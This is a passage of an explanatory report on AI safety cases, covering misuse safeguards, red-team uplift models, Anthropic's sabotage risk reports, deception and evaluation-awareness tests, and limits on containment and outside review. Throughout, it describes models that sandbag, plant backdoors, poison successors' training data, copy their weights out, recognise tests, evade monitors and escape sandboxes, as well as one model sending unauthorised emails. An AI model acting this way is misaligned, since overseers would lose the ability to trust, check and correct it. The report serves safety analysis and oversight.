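The same argument is weakening for automated AI research. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still rated the risk as "low" in its August 2026 risk report, but with less confidence than before, because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. Once a model passes every task in a test, the test can no longer show what the model is unable to do.

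Anthropic may also have been trying to rule out too narrow a risk. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) objected that Anthropic's February argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. A model that does most of a researcher's work could double the pace of progress and still fail a test of whether it can replace the researcher.

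Inability arguments remain useful for weaker models and for harms that current models can't cause. But a developer that expects its models to keep improving needs another argument ready before its tests stop ruling out dangerous capabilities.

### From red-team effort to risk

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind planned to justify deployment with an inability case while a model lacked the abilities needed for serious misuse. Once the model had those abilities, the company would use a case based on specific safeguards.

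*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), by Clymer and others, works through a safety case for an imaginary developer's AI assistant. The case is meant to show that the assistant, with its safeguards, doesn't raise the risk of a large-scale harm above a set threshold.

The developer first hires a red team, a group of people who try to defeat the safeguards, and measures how much effort they need to get answers to harmful requests. It then enters this measurement into an "uplift model", which calculates how much the assistant adds to the risk. The model accounts for how many people might attempt the harm, how much effort they would spend, and how much the assistant would improve their chances. Safeguards reduce the risk because some people give up, and others get less help in the time they have.

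Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. Suppose 1,000 people a year would try to use the assistant to cause an attack that kills 1,000 people. Without safeguards, the assistant raises each person's chance of success by 1 in 10,000. That adds an average of 0.1 attacks, or 100 deaths, a year. The red team finds that it takes 100 hours to get past the safeguards, and the developer estimates that one person in 20 would persist that long. With the safeguards, the added risk falls to five deaths a year.

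If someone then publishes a jailbreak that works in two hours, and nine people in ten would spend that long, the added risk goes back up to 90 deaths a year, 18 times higher, even though the assistant hasn't changed. The developer in the example therefore keeps the red team working after release and updates the estimate as results come in.

This is more useful than reporting that the safeguards blocked 97% of attacks, because it connects the test to the harm. It also shows a company where to focus its effort. Making a jailbreak take a day longer could greatly reduce the risk if most of it comes from attackers who give up after a few hours, but might do almost nothing if it comes from a few very determined people.

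But the calculation also depends on how many people want to cause mass casualties and how long they would keep trying, which red-teaming can't measure. The red team might also be less skilled than the attackers. In the example above, if one person in four, rather than one in 20, would persist for 100 hours, the risk would be five times higher, but the red team's results would be the same.

The case also assumes that the developer will notice and fix a problem before the risk crosses the threshold. The published example allows a month for this, which the paper calls an arbitrary stand-in. Anthropic's August report suggests that a month could be optimistic. According to ai.rud.is, the company disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it had not noticed earlier, in its classifiers, the software that screens users' requests and the model's answers. The discovery led Anthropic to take a less favourable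 view of its protection against known chemical and biological weapons.

### Anthropic's alignment arguments

Safeguards against misuse by users don't help much if the danger comes from the model itself. Anthropic has published the most detailed arguments about that risk for deployed models, starting with a trial run on Claude Opus 4. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of the model's misaligned actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic (2025) called the document "not currently load-bearing" because Opus 4 was not yet capable enough for company policy to require it.

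In February 2026 the company published a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* again rated the risk as very low but not negligible. It considers eight ways in which a model with access to an organisation's systems could cause serious harm later. For example, the model might:

- hold back its effort on safety research
- hide a backdoor in code to help a future model
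- corrupt the data used to train its successors
- copy its own weights to computers outside the company
- undermine decisions in a major government

Three of the claims that weigh against these dangers depend closely on each other. The first, as METR (2026) summarised it, is that Anthropic's current training is relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent aims of its own. Anthropic bases this on its experience with earlier models, on what its training rewards, and on how hard researchers have found it to build a subtly misaligned model on purpose. The second is that the company would have found such aims in its tests, which include simulated situations and studies of the model's internal activity. The third is Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 could not have undermined those tests, partly because it was unreliable at complex tasks.

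When it pursued narrow goals in tests, Opus 4.6 assisted with chemical weapons development and sent emails without permission, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. Anthropic could still rate the risk as very low because it was asking whether the model had a lasting aim that it would pursue through sabotage. Showing that users could safely trust the model with their email would require a different safety case.

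Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also from February, covered sabotage and other threats in a single document. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) revised the argument for a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. It added more evidence from training, including a red team's attempts to get past the monitoring of reinforcement learning. It also separately examined the abilities a deceptive model would need, such as reasoning without writing down the steps, keeping secrets, and acting carefully and decisively.

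### The August 2026 report

The next company-wide report, published on 14 August, was 186 pages long and disclosed an unreleased system called Model 2 that was more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

The argument for that rating has a more explicit structure than the earlier ones. Anthropic divides the risk by the kind of misalignment, and then considers roughly three factors for each kind:

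risk = chance that the misalignment exists × harm it could cause × chance that Anthropic fails to stop it

Anthropic has already seen examples of some kinds of misalignment, so the chance that these exist is high, and the argument depends on the other two factors. Anthropic thinks its models misbehave in these cases because they are trying too hard to do well at the task, and that it would probably catch them before they caused a catastrophe.

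Anthropic also considers severe misalignment that it hasn't found. It thinks a model that is misaligned in most situations is very unlikely to exist, because the problem would probably have shown up somewhere. If one did exist, Anthropic is only somewhat confident that it could prevent the harm. A model that misbehaves only in particular situations would be easier to miss, so there the company relies more on its monitoring and on the many things the model would have to get right to cause a catastrophe.

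One argument for the monitoring is that a misaligned model would probably attempt harm more than once. If each attempt has a 20% chance of being caught, a model that tries 20 times has about a 1% chance (0.8²⁰) of never being caught, while a model that waits for one good opportunity has an 80% chance. Anthropic limits this argument to harms it could still reverse after noticing an attempt, and argues separately about irreversible ones, such as a model copying itself to outside computers.

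Much of the report depends on Anthropic's claim that models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the methods it uses to check and control them. If the claim is true, the company can treat a lack of evidence of hidden misalignment as evidence that there isn't any. Otherwise, the clean test results, the experience with earlier models and the monitoring logs that show no problems could all be misleading for the same reason.

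So Anthropic's alignment argument contains an inability argument. The cyber template shows that this kind of argument can fail as models improve. The failure would be harder to see here, because a model could become capable of hiding its aims without any test result changing. By contrast, when OpenAI's agents became capable of attacking a real company, there was a victim to report it.

Anthropic discloses several weaknesses in its argument. It says that it is inherently hard to detect when a model is holding back effort, and that it had not yet reviewed the transcripts from a cybersecurity incident involving Mythos 5. Its argument also draws on experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned and found the bad behaviour easy to spot. Anthropic became less confident in that part after the Hugging Face attack, which showed that models nobody had trained to misbehave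 could do something very serious. METR (2026) had already disagreed with Anthropic about the Opus 4.6 report, mainly over how sensitive its alignment tests were.

These admissions count in favour of the reports. Greenblatt had expected companies to produce something much more flattering. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been sceptical of the reports at first, but that Anthropic had revealed a lot it didn't have to, some of it alarming. This candour is a reason to want more such reports, though a company can be candid about its evidence and still overrate it.

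### Testing for deception, and training for honesty

To test directly whether models could deceive their developers, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published 16 tests in 2025 of abilities they considered necessary for successful scheming. Five tested stealth, the ability to reason about oversight and get around it. The other eleven tested situational awareness, a model's ability to reason about itself, its surroundings and how people were using it. The researchers found no concerning level of either ability in the frontier models they tested.

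They used this to build an inability case, arguing that a model that can't pass these tests is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming in real use. The developer can rerun the tests on each new model and see when the argument stops working, which makes it more useful than a general impression that models are too clumsy to deceive anyone. The argument still depends on the tests being easier than scheming in real use. A model could fail an artificial test of evading a monitor and later find a weakness in the company's actual monitoring that the researchers had overlooked. The results also describe models from 2025, so they can't support a claim about the much stronger models of 2026.

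Once a model is able to deceive people, an alignment argument has to explain why it won't. Buhl and three co-authors attempted such an argument in their AISI sketch for a company's internal research agent. They considered the danger that the agent might sabotage the research, for instance by reporting false results.

Their solution is to train the agent through debate. Two copies of a model argue about the answer to a question, each trying to expose mistakes in what the other says, and a human judge picks the winner. The hope is that pointing out a lie is easier than defending one, so that honesty becomes the best way to win even when the judge couldn't have answered the question alone. The argument has four main claims:

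- The agent has become good at debate.
- An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest.
- It won't become much less honest while the company uses it, because training continues.
- The work can tolerate some mistakes.

The last claim limits where a company could use the argument. If an agent gives false results in one experiment in 100, researchers may be able to correct for it by repeating the important experiments. Repeating experiments wouldn't help if a single dishonest answer could release a pathogen or let the agent escape.

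The sketch also identifies research problems that would have to be solved first. A dishonest debater might win by building an argument so complicated that its opponent knows there must be a mistake but can't find it. A model might also avoid some strategies during training, so that the training never corrects them. The developer would need some guarantee that the model had explored its options properly. Without solutions to these problems, a developer could show that its agent wins debates but couldn't conclude that the agent is honest.

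The sketch therefore cannot support a decision today. It is still valuable as a research plan, because a laboratory can see which missing result would most strengthen the argument. Anthropic's reports are much more practical, but they offer less guidance on what could replace the claim about covert abilities if it turned out to be false for a future model.

### Sketches, decisions and training runs

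Only some of these documents concern real models, and each has a claim that its evidence doesn't fully support.

| Work | What it covers | What it tries to show | Weakest claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goemans and colleagues | An unspecified model | No unacceptable cyber risk | Novel attacks pose no unacceptable risk |
| *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* | An imaginary developer's assistant | Added risk stays below a threshold | The developer knows how many people would attack and how long they would persist |
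| Google DeepMind's deception tests | Frontier models from 2025 | Models can't cause severe harm by scheming | Failure in the tests means failure in real use |
| AISI's debate sketch | A future research agent | The agent is honest enough for its work | Success in debate means honesty |
| Bowman and colleagues | Claude Opus 4, as practice | Very low risk from misaligned actions | The company's tests would have found dangerous aims |
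| Anthropic's August report | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low risk from misalignment | The models lack strong covert abilities |

Anthropic's 2026 reports come closest to complete safety cases for real models. They name the systems, list the ways harm could happen, give evidence and reach an overall judgement. The August report covered the company's models as of 15 July and came out a month later. It could help Anthropic decide whether to keep using those models, but it came too late for anyone outside the company to object before the models were in use. An offshore operator, by contrast, would have needed HSE to accept its safety case before starting operations.

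No company appears to have published a safety case for a training run. OpenAI has presumably written some, since it says every research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved case, as Raj reported. But it has mostly published descriptions of its methods. In November, for example, OpenAI described how it backs up its sandboxes with virtual machines, which separate a model's work from the underlying computer, and with network barriers around the whole cluster. A safety case for a particular run would also have to report how those layers performed against the model in training and explain why that performance was good enough.

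Such a case would have to predict how further training will change a model, a problem that none of the published documents has solved. OpenAI said that before its largest planned run it would use smaller-scale training to study the model's behaviour, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. That evidence supports the larger run only if the model doesn't develop a dangerous new behaviour between the two scales. The company can reduce this risk by stopping at intermediate points and testing again, but at each one it still has to predict what the next stretch of training will do.

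Outsiders may soon learn more about how well this works. According to ITPro, METR will conduct two assessments focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, one of alignment and one of monitoring.

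## Whether risk can be bounded when a model's abilities are not known in advance

A developer wouldn't have to predict exactly what training will do to a model if the developer could show that the risk will stay below some limit regardless. Engineers often set such limits. A lift maker doesn't know who will use its lifts, but it can promise that the cable will hold 1,000 kg and test the cable with 1,500 kg. The promise is limited to one hazard (the cable breaking) and a range of conditions (loads up to 1,000 kg), and the test covers that range. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) calls for claims about software to be equally explicit, because no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions.

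It is hard to be that explicit about a frontier model. Karnofsky (2025) points out in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* that AI no longer has stable, well-understood limitations, and that there is a real chance it will soon do almost anything a person can do. A frontier model's hazards are therefore as open-ended as its uses, and the tests may not represent either.

### What clean tests show

Suppose a developer picks 3,000 prompts at random from the ones users will send, and the model handles all of them safely. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask how high p could be before a clean run would have less than a 5% chance of happening:

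(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a model completes 3,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is one in 1,000. At 100 million uses a day, that limit corresponds to 100,000 failures a day. The true number could be far lower, but the developer can't tell from these tests. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take 300 million tests without a failure, and a single failure among them would raise the limit by more than half.

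*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examines this problem for aircraft and nuclear plants. It argues that an engineer who knows only that a program has run for a certain time without failing should give even odds that it will run for the same time again before its first failure. To have even odds of a billion hours without failure, the engineer would first have to watch the program run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

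Testing many copies of a system at once doesn't shorten the wait for a very rare failure enough to be practical. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait for the first failure would be 114 years.

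Fixing faults as they appear also improves reliability more and more slowly, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In one military-style command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold while the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and then the clean record from before the fix is no longer reliable evidence. AI developers have the same problem when they retrain a model to block a jailbreak, since the retraining may change its behaviour elsewhere.

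Engineers have long known about these limits. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

Testing has become much cheaper since 1993, and an AI developer might well be able to afford 300 million prompts. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, warn that once engineers can run enough tests, other doubts matter more, such as whether they can trust the system that marks the results. Nobody can read 300 million answers, so the developer would need another model to grade them. If the grader misses a few unsafe answers at random, the statistics will barely change, but if it can't recognise a particular kind of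 harm, it will pass every example of it.

### Layers that fail together

Developers usually combine several safeguards. For example, a model might refuse harmful requests, a filter might check its answers, and a monitor might look for suspicious accounts. If each safeguard misses 1% of harmful requests and the misses are independent, one harmful request in a million gets past all three (0.01³).

Now suppose a tenth of each layer's misses have the same cause, such as a rare language that none of the layers handles well. That cause alone lets through 0.1% of harmful requests:

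0.001 + 0.009³ ≈ 0.001

About one request in 1,000 gets through, so the risk is 1,000 times higher than first calculated. A fourth layer that is bad at the same language would make almost no difference. The developer would do better to improve how the existing layers handle that language.

A developer could find a one-in-1,000 weakness fairly easily if its tests included that language. Rarer shared failures are much harder to find. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version of a program fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions fail independently, any given pair will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But if the true rate is once in 10 million hours, engineers could test for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. They would then assume independence and underestimate the risk by a factor of 1,000.

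Shared failures are common in practice. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. AI safeguards may share even more weaknesses if developers build them from similar models trained on much of the same data.

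### What machine learning adds

These problems affect all complex software. Machine learning adds others, the first being that a model's abilities are hard to predict. As developers use more computing power for pretraining, the model's average error in predicting text, called the loss, falls along a fairly predictable curve. Its performance on particular tasks is much less predictable. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined earlier results and found that performance closely followed a straight-line trend only 39% of the time, and that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely.

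*Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) summarises the view of some researchers that much of this unpredictability comes from how people score the tasks. For example, if a model's success rate on each step of a ten-step cyberattack rises from 70% to 90%, its chance of completing the whole attack rises from about 3% to 35%. The model's progress would look steady to someone scoring each step but sudden to someone counting only completed attacks. Better scoring helps, but *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes reliable prediction as a challenge. A safety case also has to cover completed attacks, because those do the damage.

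The loss is still useful for comparing models. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes evidence that models pretrained on the same data have the same abilities if they have the same loss. A developer could therefore learn that two models have the same abilities without knowing what those abilities are.

Testers also have to draw out the abilities a model already has, which researchers call elicitation. OpenAI's own figures suggest that this can fall far short. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart but scored about the same on predicting text. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from training after pretraining and from models that reason step by step. Even very careful testers in 2023 would have missed much of what later methods could get from a similar base model.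 The comparison is rough because the two models divide text into pieces differently, which may have affected the scores. It still suggests that when testers find a model can't do something, the finding applies only to the methods available at the time of testing.

The most direct threat to the statistics is evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that someone is testing it. This can make the model seem safer or more dangerous than it is. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a model may behave well because it has recognised a test, or badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

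Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests in ten. Only 300 of the developer's 3,000 clean results are then evidence about normal use, so the upper limit on the failure rate rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100. If the model recognises every test, the results provide no upper limit. The developer can't correct for this accurately, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

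*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested. Smaller models can recognise tests too. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports eight experiments on 37 openly available models and concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless researchers specify which kind of awareness they measured.

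Researchers can sometimes reduce this behaviour by altering a model's internal activity, but the model they then test differs from the one people will use. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) warns against simply suppressing every sign that a model is aware of being tested, because its behaviour depends on what kind of test it takes the prompt to be. The paper recommends that evaluators report each kind separately.

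Finally, people may search for cases the tests missed. If one prompt in a million gets past the safeguards, a test of 3,000 random prompts has a 99.7% chance of finding none that do. Once somebody finds such a prompt and posts it online, anyone can use it. The average failure rate from random testing is therefore a poor measure of the risk from these users. A model can also search for weaknesses, as OpenAI's agents did when they left their sandbox in July.

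### Putting a number on confidence

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify how much these doubts matter in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. They separate confidence in an argument from the level of risk it claims. For example, a developer might claim that a model has less than a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster, but be only 80% confident that its argument for this is right.

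They applied Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, to one part of the cyberattack template. The claim in this part is that the developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. The part's seven components are three claims supported directly by evidence and four assumptions that the steps of the argument hold.

For illustration, Barrett and colleagues gave the three claims probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%. After they multiplied these by the probabilities for the four assumptions, their confidence in the whole part was only 20%. A more cautious method, which adds up all the doubts, gave zero. To be 95% confident overall, a reader would need about 99.3% confidence in every component:

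0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

They thought this would be extremely difficult to achieve for any of the seven. A complete safety case has many more components, and if it had 50, each at 99.3% confidence, overall confidence would fall to about 70%.

The multiplication is probably too pessimistic for some arguments, since it assumes that every component is necessary and that the doubts are independent. A developer could support a claim with two separate arguments, so that one still holds if the other fails. But this only helps if the two don't share a weakness, and someone would have to estimate how likely a shared weakness is. Bloomfield and Rushby concluded that it may often be impossible to get reliable absolute figures.

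The probabilities for each component also have to be estimated. Barrett and colleagues propose asking a panel of language models to play the experts, which would make the estimates easier to reproduce. But similar models might all make the same mistake, so a reproducible estimate can still be wrong. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) expected expert judgement to keep an important role because some uncertainty is unavoidable.

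Unknown hazards were the hardest part to quantify. Suppose someone doubts that the developer would notice a novel attack within a day. To decide whether that doubt is acceptable, experts would have to estimate how likely and how harmful the attack is without knowing what it is. Monitoring doesn't solve this, because nobody can be sure of detecting something they have never imagined. Barrett and colleagues suggest relying more on resilience, so that people can limit the damage and recover even if the attack surprises them.

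### Limiting what the model can reach

A developer that can't bound a model's abilities may still be able to limit the damage it does. If a company gives a purchasing agent an account with $10,000 in it and the bank refuses overdrafts, the agent can't spend more than $10,000 from that account, however capable it is. The limit depends on the bank's software, which engineers understand much better than they understand the model. But the limit covers only the money, so the agent could still order something dangerous or send a fraudulent email.

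A training run can have similar limits. The developer can keep the model away from customer data, cap its computing time and disconnect its servers from the internet. The worst likely outcome may then be some damaged equipment and lost research. However, these limits hold only if the model can't break out, so the developer still has to know something about its hacking ability. Whether the model can break out is a narrower question than what it can do in general. Physical separation makes that question easier to answer, because a server with no network connection is harder to escape from than one whose connection is blocked by software.

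These limits work less well once people outside the developer receive the model's answers. If the model explains how to make a pathogen, the developer can't take the explanation back. Allowing only vetted laboratories to use the model would reduce the number of people who could get the explanation, but not the harm that one of them could do. Publishing the model's weights would remove the limits on access as well.

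### Taking small steps

The argument for building up to a very capable model in small steps, with a new safety case at each step, relies partly on each model being similar to the last. But Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that nobody has a convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. Two models might differ by only a few weeks of training, yet one might be able to complete a cyberattack that the other can't.

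A good record also provides less reassurance than one might expect. If a method has succeeded n times out of n and we know nothing else about it, Littlewood and Strigini estimate its chance of succeeding next time as:

(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

After ten safe models, the formula gives an 11/12 probability that the next one will be safe, which leaves an 8% chance that it won't be. Reducing that to 1% would take 98 safe models. Even these estimates are optimistic, because the formula is valid only if each attempt is equally difficult, and every new model is meant to be more capable than the last.

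Small steps work better when they increase the number of users. After one million uses without a failure, the 95% upper limit on expected failures is about three in the next million uses, or 30 in the next ten million. A developer that expands access gradually can therefore keep the expected number of failures within what it can fix. This is a sensible way to control common, visible mistakes, but it doesn't help if the first failure would be a catastrophe or if an attacker waits until the model is widely available.

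Developers also need a rule for when to write a new safety case. OpenAI's requirement applies to frontier reinforcement learning runs that it expects to make a model meaningfully more capable, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. That rule depends on predicting a run's effects, so a run that OpenAI expected to be minor could produce an unexpected ability without a new safety case. A rule based on the amount of computing used would be cruder but easier to apply correctly.

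### Expiry dates and tripwires

New tools and jailbreaks can undermine the safety case for an unchanged model, so the case could expire on a set date unless the developer renewed it. Suppose a company's safeguards would still be sufficient if users found ways to double the length of the tasks its model can complete. If new tools have recently doubled that length every six months, the case should expire in less than six months. If a review takes two months, the company would need to start the next one by the fourth month. Offshore platforms can wait five years between thorough reviews because oil and gas don't become more hazardous in that time.

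A tripwire is a warning sign, agreed in advance, that suspends the safety case before its expiry date. Many companies already have something similar. METR counted twelve developers with published safety policies, whose common elements included capability thresholds. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for smaller developers, begins with cheap tests of general ability and sets "pre-hazard" thresholds below the levels considered hazardous.

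Tripwires could also cover the assumptions behind a safety case. A developer might suspend its case if someone publishes a jailbreak that takes under ten hours, if the monitoring system goes down, or if the model recognises more than a tenth of its tests. Reviewers would agree more easily on whether one of these events had happened than on a general question such as whether the model has become too dangerous.

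The tripwire must be far enough below the dangerous level to give the developer time to react. If a model's score on a hacking test can rise by 20 points between two checks, a tripwire set 10 points below the dangerous level may go off too late. It may not go off at all if the model deliberately does badly on the test. Expiry dates and tripwires are therefore much more useful against gradual, measurable changes than against sudden or hidden ones.

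### OpenAI's proposed thresholds

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed industry-wide thresholds for how capable models become relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the idea in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November, and Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, developed it in *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November.

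The main measure would be perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Pachocki reports the logarithm of perplexity, where lower is better. The last column below assumes natural logarithms, the usual choice.

| Model | Log-perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it | Perplexity |
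|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | Fluent conversation | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | Productive step-by-step reasoning | 2.5 |
| An unnamed OpenAI model | 0.76 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics | 2.1 |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | Unknown | 2.0 |

Pachocki says it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these scores. He expects further transformative abilities to appear in the last range, but he doesn't know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. He also expects models to get better at recognising tests and current methods of checking alignment to work less well.

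Perplexity is attractive as a trigger partly because a developer can predict a model's loss, and therefore its perplexity, fairly well before a large training run. The developer could then know in advance that the model would cross a threshold, even without knowing what it would be able to do. Perplexity is probably also harder for a model to fake than behaviour, because pretraining directly rewards accurate prediction.

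But perplexity can miss large gains in capability. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 would have fallen on the same side of almost any threshold, although the later model could do far more. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes models much more capable without improving their perplexity. A company could stay just short of a perplexity limit and keep making its model more dangerous with reinforcement learning. OpenAI therefore proposes other evaluations alongside perplexity, which brings back the problems of elicitation and evaluation awareness.

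Evenly spaced thresholds could also allow bigger and bigger jumps in ability. Some of any text is impossible to predict, so the score can't fall to zero, and nobody knows where it will stop. If the lowest possible score were 0.60, a fall from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half of the avoidable error, and a further fall of only 0.05 would remove half of what was left. OpenAI expects smaller improvements in the score to mean larger gains in intelligence as models approach that limit.

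Comparing scores across companies is also difficult. OpenAI measured its scores on its own internal code, and other developers train on different data and divide text differently. Microsoft reported a directly comparable score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, but only because it divided text the same way and OpenAI let it use the same test data. A common test would need a wider range of material, because a model could be poor at predicting OpenAI's code and still know a great deal about pathogens.

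The first threshold would test whether developers can monitor their models. Pachocki suggests they might first have to develop a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Those monitors may become less effective as models do more of their computation without writing it down, Brockman explained, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. A developer that passed this threshold would have shown that it could probably see a problem emerging, but it would still have to show that it could stop the problem in time.

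Pachocki set no first limit or date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. Perplexity could be a reasonable way to decide when a developer must write a new safety case, but it can't show that the model is safe, because nobody knows which abilities come with a given score.

### Which hazards can be bounded

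Whether a developer can set a meaningful limit depends on the hazard.

| Hazard | What could limit the risk | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Common mistakes in ordinary use | Random tests, then gradual release | The tests resemble normal use and the grader notices the mistakes |
| Misuse of a known dangerous ability | Layered safeguards, vetted users and tripwires for new jailbreaks | The layers rarely fail together and the testers are as skilled as the attackers |
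| Gradual growth in a measured ability | Small steps, expiry dates and tripwires | Testers draw out the full ability and leave a large enough margin |
| Damage by an agent in a closed system | Limits on access, money and time | The agent can't break out |
| An ability nobody has tested for | Limits on access and consequences | The limits hold against that ability too |
| Hidden aims in a model that recognises tests | Limits on access and consequences | The limits hold even if the model is looking for a way around them |
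| Catastrophic misuse of published weights | Nothing the developer controls after release | The model was incapable of the harm from the start |

For common mistakes, a developer can calculate a useful estimate of the risk and improve it with more data. For an untested ability or hidden aims, any estimate would be mostly guesswork, so the developer has to rely on containment. Containment is easiest to defend during training and limited internal use. But developers earn their money by connecting the model to the internet or giving it to millions of people, which makes containment much harder to defend.

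Littlewood and Strigini see three honest choices when engineers can't demonstrate the required level of safety. Society can use the system with limited confidence, refuse to use it, or accept a lower standard, at least at first. They consider accepting a lower standard a social and political decision about acceptable risk, and think technical evidence shouldn't be overstated to justify it.

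## Whether outsiders can check a developer's safety case

A reader can't tell from a safety case alone whether the developer has overstated its evidence, because the developer chose what to include. An outsider has to examine the underlying evidence. Since 2025, AI companies have let a few outside groups do some of this, on terms the companies largely set. In November 2026, OpenAI went further and agreed to host embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a developer with access to internal models, data and staff.

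### Reading, repeating and auditing

Suppose a developer claims that its agents can't leave their sandbox, and that staff would get an alert within 30 minutes if one did. An outsider who reads the argument might notice that the developer hasn't explained who answers alerts at night. An outsider who repeats the tests would have the same model try to break out of the sandbox. An auditor would check whether the monitor ran on every job last month and whether anyone answered its alerts.

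A safety case can pass one of these checks and fail another. For example, a reviewer could have read a sound argument for Anthropic's classifiers, or retested them where they were working, and still missed the eleven-month gap in them. An auditor with the operating records would have been more likely to find it.

To make all three checks, a reviewer needs:

- saved versions of the model from different points in training, called checkpoints, to find out when a behaviour appeared
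- the training data, tasks and scores, to see what the training rewarded
- full transcripts of the tests, including any the developer left out of its case
- the log of incidents and near misses
- conversations with the staff who did the work
- enough computing power to run the tests again

Until recently, most outside evaluators tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests at that stage couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. They also can't establish whether a company's monitors cover every internal use of a model.

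Outsiders may lack the computing power to check a safety case, even when a company is willing to share everything else. In 2025 OpenAI tested how dangerous its openly downloadable gpt-oss models could become if someone retrained them for harm. Few organisations outside the largest developers could run those experiments, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), so the company asked outsiders to review its methods and results. OpenAI changed the experiments in response to their comments, but the reviewers still had to rely on the company to run them.

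### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since the pilot on Claude Opus 4. In the pilot, METR (2025) read the full report alongside the redacted public version and asked for more evidence, which Anthropic supplied in writing and in conversation. Both organisations revised their documents several times as a result. METR thought Anthropic's stated reasons justified the redactions on balance. Anthropic acknowledged that METR's questions had revealed problems and sped up some changes in its practices.

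Anthropic again shared the unredacted text when METR reviewed its report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR assessed a version from 11 February and a revised one from 3 March. It found the evidence generally clear, but it wanted more analysis in places and disputed how sensitive the alignment tests were (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026).

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about automated research with access to five passages removed from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR objected that the argument left out a partial speed-up of research. It then published an updated review alongside the original and expected Anthropic to change the public report to match. METR still recommended the original review to readers because it covers the argument as Anthropic first submitted it.

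These reviews can reveal a missing step in the reasoning, and they give the public some assurance about evidence it can't see. But METR mostly checked an argument that Anthropic had built from evidence it had collected itself, so METR would probably miss an incident that the company never recorded.

### Testing the safeguards

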